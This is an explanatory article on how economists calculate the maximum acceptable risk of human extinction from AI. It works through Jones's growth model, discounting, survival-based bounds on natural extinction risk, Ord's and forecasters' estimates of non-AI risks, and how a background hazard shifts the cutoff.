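# How the Tolerable Risk of Extinction from AI Depends on the Risk of Extinction from Everything Else

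## How do economists calculate a maximum acceptable risk from AI?

The tolerable risk of extinction from AI is the highest probability of AI killing everyone that a society should accept in return for the possibility of faster economic growth, longer lives, or both. Economists calculate it with much the same tools that governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety. They assign values to a year of life and to extra consumption, choose a rate at which the future counts for less than the present, and then work out how large a risk the gains would justify.

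The best-known calculation comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks when humanity should continue developing AI and when it should stop. The maximum acceptable risk it finds ranges from about 2% to more than 90%, depending on a handful of assumptions. Its equations leave out the background hazard, which is the yearly rate of human extinction from all causes other than AI, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid. This hazard seems relevant because a species with a million years ahead of it has more to lose from a gamble than one with five hundred. Whether it should change the maximum acceptable risk depends on how the calculation works.

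### Two futures and a gamble

Calculations of this kind compare two futures. In one, nobody builds the AI, and incomes and lifespans carry on roughly as they have. In the other, somebody builds it and humanity faces a single draw: with probability δ everyone dies at once, and with probability 1 − δ everyone lives on in a better world. A social planner, the economist's imaginary decision-maker who wants total welfare to be as high as possible, assigns a welfare total U to each future and zero to extinction. Building the AI is worthwhile as long as

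(1 − δ) × U(with AI) ≥ U(without AI).

The tolerable AI risk, or cutoff, is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The maximum acceptable risk therefore depends only on the ratio between the value of the future if AI succeeds and its value without AI. If success made the future twice as good, the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction. If success made it 5% better, the planner would accept a risk of a little under 5%. Jones could have assigned extinction a value other than zero, but given that choice, life must have a positive value. If its value were negative, the planner would prefer extinction.

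Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same comparison and get far lower numbers in some cases because of how they scale utility. Jones lets the planner choose only once, between building AI now and never building it. He acknowledges that waiting or spending on safety might reduce the risk before AI is built.

### Hazard rates and discounting

A hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens, provided it has not happened already. If humanity faces a constant hazard h of extinction, the probability that it survives for t years is e^(−ht), where e is the constant 2.718. Turning a probability p per century into a yearly hazard means setting e^(−100h) equal to 1 − p and solving:

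h = −ln(1 − p) / 100.

A risk of one in six per century is equivalent to an annual hazard of −ln(5/6)/100 = 0.00182, or 0.18%. Conversely, a risk of one in 870,000 a year is equivalent to 1 − e^(−100/870,000) per century, which is about 0.011%, or one in 8,700. These two risks are roughly the ends of the range of published estimates. Dividing the risk per century by 100 is a good approximation only when the risk is small. For example, a hazard of 1% a year amounts to 63% a century, not 100%. The expected time to extinction is 1/h, where h is the annual hazard, so if the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would last about 550 years on average.

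Discounting has the same mathematical form. A planner who discounts at rate r multiplies welfare t years from now by e^(−rt). At 2% a year, welfare a century away counts for 13.5% of welfare today, and a constant flow of one unit a year forever has a discounted total of 1/r = 50 units. Jones's 2% is an effective discount rate, R, which is the sum of pure time preference minus the birth rate (1%) and individual mortality (another 1%, corresponding to a life expectancy of 100 years). Births and deaths affect the rate because his planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive, and they change how many people are alive in later years.

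Discounting this heavily can make even certain extinction acceptable if it is far enough away. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with a 3% discount rate, a prospect of 30% growth and moderately high risk aversion would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided that extinction came at least 196 years later.

Now add a background hazard. Welfare in year t counts only if somebody is alive to enjoy it, so the planner multiplies the discount weight by the probability of survival:

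e^(−Rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(R + h)t).

A constant hazard therefore has the same effect as extra discounting, and every r in the formulas becomes R + h. Houlden (2024) explains in a footnote to *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* that if there is a 99% chance that we are alive next year, a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units today, just as under 1% discounting. Jones's baseline amounts to setting h = 0.

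The equivalence holds only for a planner who counts only expected lives. Such a planner considers the certain death of 10% of the population as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones adopts this view but notes that many people intuitively reject it, which could justify lower cutoffs than his. One reason they might, according to Growiec and Prettner, is that a population can recover from individual deaths by having children but not from extinction.

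### Curvature, the ceiling and the value of a year of life

The remaining ingredient is a conversion between money and survival. Jones uses a standard utility function, which gives a person who consumes c per year the utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

The curvature γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, the formula becomes log utility, ū + ln c, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value they get from one more dollar. Doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter with γ = 2 and to an eighth with γ = 3.

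With log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, so utility rises without limit. When γ exceeds 1, the second term in the formula is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Much of the disagreement about the growth benefits of AI is over this ceiling and how close people in rich countries already are to it.

Jones's calculation depends on the value of a year of life, v, which he defines as u(c)/(u′(c)c). Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year at average consumption c. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts this to dollars, and dividing by c converts it to years of average consumption. In US estimates, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Jones sets consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

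If today's consumption is the unit, so that c = 1, then u′(1) = 1 and utility today is simply v = 6. The ceiling follows:

ū = v + 1/(γ − 1),

which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. On this calibration with γ = 2, the average American already enjoys six of the seven units of utility that any amount of money could provide. Unlimited wealth would make a year of life one-sixth better. With γ = 3 it would make it one-twelfth better.

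### Jones's cutoff, step by step

Jones's main model, his dynamic one, lets consumption grow at a constant rate g and adds up discounted utility over all future time. With starting consumption of 1 and γ above 1, utility in year t is ū − [1/(γ − 1)] × e^(−(γ−1)gt): the ceiling, minus a shortfall that growth gradually closes. Weighting by e^(−rt) and integrating gives

U = [v + 1/(γ − 1)] / r − [1/(γ − 1)] / [r + (γ − 1)g].

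The first term is the welfare of a world that starts at the ceiling, and the second is the welfare humanity loses because it takes time to reach that ceiling.

Jones assumes 2% growth without AI and 10% with it. For γ = 2, v = 6 and r = 2%, the steps are:

- The world at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U = 325.
- With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so U = 341.7.
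- The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Quintupling the growth rate forever makes the future about 5% better, so the planner accepts a risk of about 5%. Jones runs the same calculation for other curvatures and for two more powerful kinds of AI. One also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The other produces a "singularity", meaning infinite consumption from the first day. His cutoffs are as follows.

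| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The cutoffs in the 10% growth column depend mostly on the choice of γ. Near log utility, the planner accepts roughly a one-in-three risk of extinction for faster growth. With exactly log utility, U is v/r + g/r², or 350 without AI and 550 with it, which makes the cutoff 36.4%. Jones does not report this figure, but it follows from his set-up. He finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, since the planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. He points to a large economic literature that concentrates on γ above 1.

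When γ = 2, a singularity raises the cutoff surprisingly little. It eliminates the shortfall, so U rises to 350 and the cutoff to 1 − 325/350, or about 7.1%. The planner would accept only 2.3 percentage points more risk for infinite consumption than for 10% growth.

The ceiling on utility does not limit the gains from lower mortality, which reduces the discount rate. With r down from 2% to 1.5%, the world at the ceiling is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting the shortfall of 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7 gives U = 458.0 and a cutoff of 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%. Longer life accounts for nearly all of this. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the same formula would give 25.8%, a figure that Jones does not report. He describes mortality gains as being "in the same units" as existential risk because both concern how many years people live, and neither passes through the utility function.

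Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. His large cutoffs do not require this permanent growth, as he shows with a simpler example. Suppose that N people are born each year, each lives for a fixed span, and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling the span doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who counts total welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it. The large cutoffs still depend on treating additional years lived as good in proportion to their number.

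Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With γ = 2, a 10% risk is too high for an AI that only raises growth, but well below the maximum for one that also doubles lifespans. This comparison is loose because existential risk often includes outcomes other than extinction.

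### How much rests on the value of life

The later Jones paper also updates the value-of-life inputs. It values a life at $10 million and takes annual consumption to be $56,000 per person, so the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes v about 4.5, down from 6 in the earlier calibration. Putting 4.5 into the 2023 formula with γ = 2 gives U of 250 without AI and 266.7 with it, which raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 6.25%. A lower value of life therefore raises the acceptable risk, but only modestly within the range of values that governments use.

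Outside that range it is enormous, which explains the very low numbers in Growiec and Prettner. They define utility so that it equals zero at subsistence, and they measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level. Their log-utility results imply that starting consumption is about 47,000 of these units, which looks like an income in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar a year. With γ = 2, their function makes a year of life worth c − 1 years of consumption, or roughly 47,000, compared with 6 in Jones. At American consumption levels, that is more than $2 billion for one year of one person's life. People whose utility is already that close to its maximum would gain almost nothing from growth, so at a 3% discount rate and 10% growth the tolerable risk falls to 0.00085%.

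At γ = 1.5, the same scale makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. For that γ, with 3% discounting and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's table gives a tolerable risk of 0.0028, or 0.28% (their text prints 0.0028%, apparently by mistake). At γ = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, and their cutoffs, such as 19.5% for 10% growth and 3% discounting, are of the same order as Jones's. Jones's cutoffs are the better guide for γ above 1 because he ties v to estimates of what people pay to avoid danger, and Growiec and Prettner do not. Their broader warning that a higher γ sharply lowers the tolerable risk holds on either scale.

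### Which version of the figures

The cutoffs in the table come from the working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued in November 2023. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones's summaries of the research agree with the working paper, with one discrepancy.

The slides for Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which credit the journal article, list a maximum acceptable risk of 33% for log utility, and 25% for γ = 3 when AI halves mortality. Both are close to the 2023 results. For γ of 2 or 3 without mortality gains, however, the slides list "2% or less", while the 2023 table gives 4.9% for γ = 2. The slides do not list their inputs, so the difference could come from a revised calibration or from loose rounding that is right only for γ = 3. In *At what point do we decide AI's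 risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, which fits the working paper better. He also cautioned there that none of his results is a prediction or a prescription. The 4.9% is the safer baseline because anyone can reproduce it from the formula and inputs above.

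### What a background hazard does to the calculation

In the dynamic model, a background hazard that is constant and unaffected by AI matters only because it raises the discount rate r. A higher discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff, so a background hazard can do either.

Jones also tries the opposite change, discounting the future less. Lowering the rate of time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45% cuts the full discount rate r from 2% to 0.55%. For a singularity with γ = 2, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as r does. But if the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a planner who cares about the distant future puts great weight on how many people live in it.

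The curvature of utility can also reverse the effect of patience. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. This is true in their results for log utility, where the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 19.5% to 67.9% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. At γ = 2, however, the cutoff falls from 0.00085% to 0.00018%. With log utility, the gap in utility between a world growing at 10% and one growing at 2% keeps widening, so giving the far future more weight favors the gamble. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and ordinary growth brings people near it within a century or two. The far future is then about equally good with or without AI, so giving it more weight mainly increases the loss from extinction.

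Jones's other model, the simple one with which his paper begins, is static, and in it the background hazard makes no difference at all. The planner there decides how many years T to run the AI. Each year raises consumption at rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk d. (Jones writes δ for this as well, although it is a yearly rate here and a one-off probability in the dynamic model.) He then collapses time: all of the growth and all of the risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays constant for ever. For a population of N, expected welfare is

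e^(−dT) × N × u(c) / r, with c = e^(gT).

One more year of AI costs a fraction d of everything, or d × u(c), and gains g × u′(c)c. Both amounts come with the same multiplier N/r, which cancels. The planner should run the AI until

v(c) = g/d,

that is, until a year of life is worth as many years of consumption as the ratio of growth to risk. Replacing r by R + h changes nothing. A background hazard makes extinction a smaller loss, because there was less future to lose, and makes wealth a smaller gain in exactly the same proportion, because there is less time to enjoy it.

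Jones sets g = 10% and tries two yearly risks, d = 1% and d = 2%, which he describes as made up. At d = 1%, the AI should run until v rises from 6 to g/d = 10. Under log utility, v rises with ln c, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with a cumulative extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption is 57% higher, which takes 4.5 years at a 4% cumulative risk. With γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years at a 2% cumulative risk. At d = 2%, g/d is 5, already below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. The planner uses the AI only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or 1.67%.

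The cancellation depends on assuming that everything happens at once and that there is no growth without AI. Houlden instead spreads the risk over time and allows 2% growth in years when the AI is off. Near log utility, with AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one of his calibrations. In another, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

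A short derivation that neither he nor Jones gives shows what has changed. Under log utility, once the AI is off, the future is worth v(c)/r + g₀/r², where g₀ is ordinary growth. Running the AI slightly longer gains (g − g₀)/r per year and costs d times the whole value of that future. Setting the two equal gives

v(c) = (g − g₀)/d − g₀/r.

With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 8 − 0.02/r. At r = 5% it equals 7.6, and the AI should run for 16 years. At r = 1% it equals 6, and the AI should not run. The answer therefore depends again on the discount rate, including any hazard that adds to it. In this case a higher hazard favours running the AI for longer, because it reduces the value of the ordinary growth humanity would have had anyway.

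Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, which asks the related question of how much to pay to lower AI risk, briefly discusses other dangers. He wrote that other existential risks could enter through the discount factor, and that if they are small they will not much affect the calibration. His August 2025 slides for the paper give nuclear war and asteroid impact as examples. "Small" here means small relative to R. A hazard of one in six per century adds 0.18 percentage points to the 2% rate in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an increase of one-eleventh. For a planner who discounts at only 0.1% a year, the same hazard would nearly triple the rate.

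## How likely is human extinction from causes other than AI?

Estimates of the annual risk of human extinction from causes other than AI range from less than one in 870,000 to about one in 550, so the highest is roughly 1,600 times the lowest. They differ mainly because the low estimates cover only natural dangers, while the high ones include man-made dangers. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions also threatened our ancestors, so the length of time humans have survived limits how high the risk from them can be. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and some of the pathogens that worry researchers do not exist yet, so estimates of those dangers rely mostly on expert judgement.

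### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

The low figures come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. That record reflects every natural cause of extinction, including those that nobody has identified, whereas a sum of the risks from known natural hazards might miss some causes.

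Their method assumes a constant yearly hazard μ, which fits the fossil histories of many groups of species, so the chance of surviving t years is again e^(−μt). If the hazard were one in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−20), or about one in 485 million. If it were one in a million a year, the chance would have been 82%. Our survival is therefore very strong evidence against a natural hazard of one in 10,000 a year, but almost no evidence against one in a million.

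To get a bound, they choose how improbable a survival record they are willing to accept and solve for μ:

- If they reject any hazard that gave humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long, then μ is at most −ln(0.1)/200,000, or about one in 87,000 a year.
- If they reject only hazards that gave it less than a one-in-a-million chance, then μ is at most −ln(0.000001)/200,000, or roughly one in 14,000 a year.

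They describe the natural hazard as likely to be below one in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below one in 14,000. The one-in-ten figure is the chance that humanity would survive this long given the hazard. The chance of the hazard given our survival would also depend on what someone believed beforehand, so "likely" and "almost guaranteed" don't express probabilities in the ordinary sense. Both bounds are upper limits, and the true natural hazard could be far lower.

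A longer record gives a tighter bound. Fossils from Morocco, which may belong to early *Homo sapiens*, are about 315,000 years old. Using that age lowers the bounds to one in 137,000 and one in 23,000. The figure of one in 870,000 uses the 2 million years since the origin of the genus *Homo* and the one-in-ten threshold.

The genus record is a weaker guide to the risk facing a single species, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, as *Homo* did after *Homo erectus* died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. The highest mammalian extinction rate they cite is equivalent to one in 560,000 a year. These rates are well below the bounds of one in 14,000 and one in 87,000, but the mammalian rate is a little above one in 870,000. One in 870,000 therefore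 looks more like a typical extinction rate for a species such as ours than a firm upper bound. However, *Homo sapiens* has a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which all tend to protect a species.

### Could the survival record be a matter of luck?

Anyone who studies humanity's survival record belongs to a species that survived. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species able to study its past will find a long survival record, however dangerous its world was. Humanity's record would then be weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

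Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for this bias by adding a second event, "observerhood", which occurs when a species becomes able to collect and analyse data about its own survival. They then recalculate the bounds given that observerhood comes before extinction.

In their simplest model, species become observers by chance at a constant rate, as they might if language depended on a lucky mutation. Even if becoming observers is extremely rare, the one-in-14,000 bound loosens by a factor of only about 1.2, and the one-in-87,000 bound by less than 2, because species in dangerous worlds have to become observers quickly or not at all. Suppose a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years but would typically take a million to become observers. The few species that do become observers will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their record of survival will be short. Humanity's long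 record is therefore still evidence that the hazard was low.

Of two other models, one allows observers to become more likely to appear over time, and the other requires several steps to happen in order. In both, the bias stays limited unless it is close to impossible for observers to appear early. The second model needs 16 steps to make a 200,000-year survival record unsurprising at the one-in-14,000 hazard. With that many steps, the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

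The bias makes the survival record completely uninformative only if becoming observers takes a fixed amount of time. If it always took 200,000 years, every observer would have a record at least that long, whatever the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The researchers also argue that anyone who thinks humanity survived by extraordinary luck should allow for equally extraordinary luck in developing science early. At an annual hazard of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is the one in 485 million calculated above (the paper gives one in 200 million).

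The rates of known catastrophes also support the bounds. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the huge lava flows associated with several mass extinctions occur about every 20 to 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, occurring every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most would probably not threaten extinction. Human communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

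### Why the bounds do not apply to man-made dangers

The survival record can set an upper limit only on hazards that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. For the nuclear age, 81 years of survival and the same one-in-ten threshold rule out only hazards above −ln(0.1)/81, or 2.8% a year. At 0.18% a year, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving from 1945 until now, so that survival is of almost no help in choosing between the estimates of man-made risk.

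Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example of how a man-made hazard could exceed their bounds. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least one in 3,000, more than four times the one-in-14,000 bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year, so this does not estimate the risk across the whole nuclear age.

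Natural hazards may also have become more dangerous because of how people now live. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the survival record does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their bounds do not cover such cases. But they point out that for a natural disease to pose an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tighter bound is right, which would make nearly all of the risk man-made.

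### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the survival paper, estimated the man-made risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Besides extinction, this includes a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

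The total also includes AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's estimates, listed below, to compare AI with the other dangers.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
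| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord does not publish a total without AI, but it follows from his estimates if the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding every catastrophe other than one from AI is

(29/30)² × (49/50) × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)² = 0.913.

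The remaining non-AI risk is 8.7% a century, or between one in eleven and one in twelve. As a yearly hazard, this is −ln(0.9128)/100, or 0.091%. Including AI multiplies the 0.913 chance of avoiding a non-AI catastrophe by 9/10, for a total risk of 17.8%, close to Ord's rounded figure of one in six. Working backwards from exactly one in six gives a non-AI risk of 7.4%, but Ord's estimates are too rough for the difference to matter.

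Using one in six as the background hazard in Jones's model would therefore count AI twice, once as the risk of building it and again as a danger in a world where nobody builds it. This mistake doubles the background hazard from 0.091% to 0.182% a year.

### How far to trust the figure without AI

Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other man-made risks account for 8.4 of the 8.7 percentage points in Ord's estimate. Without them, the risk would be about 0.3% a century, or one in 31,000 a year, which is below the survival bound of one in 14,000. Whether the non-AI hazard is large therefore depends almost entirely on future technologies and on dangers that nobody has identified.

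These entries also have the least evidence behind them. The "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a 2017 paper, judged extinction from an engineered pathogen to be extremely unlikely but not impossible. He also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone unless combined with some other disaster.

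On Ord's figures, the risk of extinction alone must be lower than 8.7%, since some of the catastrophes he counts would leave survivors. He does not separate the outcomes, so it is unclear how much lower. The 8.7% figure still has some relevance to a planner like Jones's, because a permanent collapse of civilisation would leave people alive but eliminate most of the welfare that the planner expected from future growth.

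Ord warns that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3. Dividing all the non-AI entries by 3 gives a total of 3.0% a century (a yearly hazard of 0.03%), and multiplying them by 3 gives 24.6% (0.28% a year). The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even this range may be too narrow. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that uncertainty about orders of magnitude may be appropriate for risks like these.

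The estimates also assume humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the dangers. Ord thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, published in February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed since he wrote the book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen with the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching expiry of the last US–Russian arms control treaty and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He found no clear direction for pandemic risk, since Covid had exposed weak institutions but also led to much faster vaccine development. He gave no new numbers, saying that his originals were heavily rounded and that none had "moved that far".

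The changes in nuclear and climate risk would barely affect the non-AI total. Tripling the nuclear estimate would raise the total only from 8.7% to 8.9%. A change in Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics would affect it far more. In a later interview on The Generalist podcast, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the overall risk at roughly one in six.

### Extinction in government discount rates

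Economists included the risk of extinction in their calculations well before Ord's book. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the UK government, Nicholas Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of human extinction. This amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction in a century.

Stern did not derive the 0.1% from estimates of separate dangers, and he acknowledged that it seemed high. If that annual hazard had applied throughout the 200,000 years of human history, our chance of surviving this long would have been e^(−200), or less than one in 10^86. The figure is therefore plausible only if the hazard began recently.

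Stern's figure is very close to the 0.091% that follows from Ord's estimates. This agreement is weak support for either figure, since both are judgements and Ord's covers a wider class of catastrophes than Stern's, which is for extinction.

The UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to evaluating public spending, makes a much larger allowance. The 2022 edition sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, of which 1 percentage point is for catastrophic risk. Here, a catastrophe is anything that would eliminate a project's returns or change them radically and unpredictably. The 2003 edition gave technological obsolescence as an example, along with natural disasters and major wars. A new railway could lose its value in many ways that would leave humanity unharmed. If the 1% were treated as an annual risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within a century, so it should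 not be used that way.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similarly broad allowance but shows the components separately. One of its estimates adds a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2100 to a 5.1% chance of extinction. Spread over 77 years, the combined 30.1% is equivalent to a hazard of 0.46% a year, less than a fifth of which is for extinction. A discount rate that includes a "risk" or "catastrophe" term may therefore greatly overstate the background hazard that belongs in Jones's model.

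### What forecasters expect

The extinction figure in that paper came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate a range of risks and try to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. These totals include extinction caused by AI, for which the median estimates were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists.

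Removing the AI risk in the same way as from Ord's total leaves a risk by 2100 of 0.62% for the superforecasters (1 − 0.99/0.9962) and 3.1% for the specialists (1 − 0.94/0.97). Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, these risks are equivalent to annual hazards of 0.008% and 0.040%. The calculation is approximate because the median forecaster for total risk may not be the median forecaster for AI risk.

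The superforecasters' non-AI hazard is only slightly above the survival bound of one in 14,000, or 0.007%. They evidently thought that man-made dangers other than AI were very unlikely to kill everyone. The specialists were more worried about biology, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 1%. Ord's estimate of one in 30 is more than three times as high, but it covers a longer period and a wider set of outcomes.

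A 2008 survey implies a higher non-AI hazard than Ord's estimates do. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed experts on global catastrophic risks, who put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. Removing the AI risk leaves 14.7% over 92 years, or 0.17% a year. This is close to 0.182%, although that is the wrong non-AI figure to take from Ord. ÓhÉigeartaigh cautions that both the survey results and Ord's estimates are subjective, and that most of the risk in both comes from emerging or future technologies.

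The table puts the AI and non-AI estimates from each group side by side, with the non-AI figures converted to a full century.

| Source | Risk from AI | Other risks, per century | Other risks, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 3.9% | 0.040% |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe) | 10% in 100 years | 8.7% | 0.091% |
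| Expert survey, 2008 | 5% by 2100 | 15.9% | 0.17% |

In all four rows, the risk from everything else is greater than or similar to the risk from AI, but the estimates of each risk differ by a factor of more than 20.

AI researchers disagree just as widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 of them in which 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI.

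These estimates are not exactly comparable to a tolerable AI risk. Jones's cutoffs are for the chance of extinction if somebody builds the AI, while most of the forecasts also include the possibility that nobody builds it in time. If someone put the total AI risk at 10% and the chance of the technology arriving this century at 50%, the risk from building it would be 20%.

This could change the advice. For an AI that only raised growth, with γ = 2, Jones's cutoff was 4.9%. The specialists' 3% is below that, but would be above it if they thought the chance of the AI being built by 2100 was less than about 60%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would stay below the cutoff unless they thought that chance was less than about 8%.

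### Reference values for the background hazard

The values below cover the range of published estimates. The conversions assume that the hazard stays constant for a century, which is questionable for dangers that depend on future technologies.

| Hazard per year | Chance per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (0.0001%) | 0.011%, or 1 in 8,700 | Natural causes only, from the record of the genus *Homo* |
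| 1 in 14,000 (0.007%) | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 | Natural causes only, the most cautious bound from 200,000 years of survival |
| 0.091% | 8.7%, or 1 in 11.5 | Ord's estimates without AI, including catastrophes short of extinction |
| 0.1% | 9.5%, or 1 in 10.5 | Stern's allowance for extinction |
| 0.182% | 16.7%, or 1 in 6 | Ord's total including AI, which double-counts AI if used as a background hazard; close to the non-AI hazard in the 2008 survey |

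## What if AI leaves the other dangers as they are?

Suppose the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts is the same whether or not anybody builds the AI. Both futures then share the background hazard h, which adds to the discount rate of each in Jones's dynamic model, so r becomes R + h. Jones does not give the cutoffs below, which come from substituting R + h for r in his formulas.

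### The cutoff at four discount rates

Take the case with γ = 2, v = 6, and growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. Multiplying both welfare totals by r gives 7 − r/(r + 0.02) without AI and 7 − r/(r + 0.10) with it. The cutoff then simplifies to

δ* = 0.08 / (0.82 + 6r + 0.014/r), with r = R + h.

At Jones's r of 2%, the denominator is 0.82 + 0.12 + 0.70 = 1.64 and the cutoff is 4.9%, as before. Adding a hazard of one in six per century raises r to 2.18%. The denominator then falls to 0.82 + 0.13 + 0.64 = 1.59, and the cutoff rises to 5.0%. The table repeats this calculation for the reference hazards and for planners who discount less.

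| Shared hazard per year | R = 2% | R = 0.5% | R = 0.1% | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.54% | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.58% | 0.04% |
| 0.091% (Ord without AI) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
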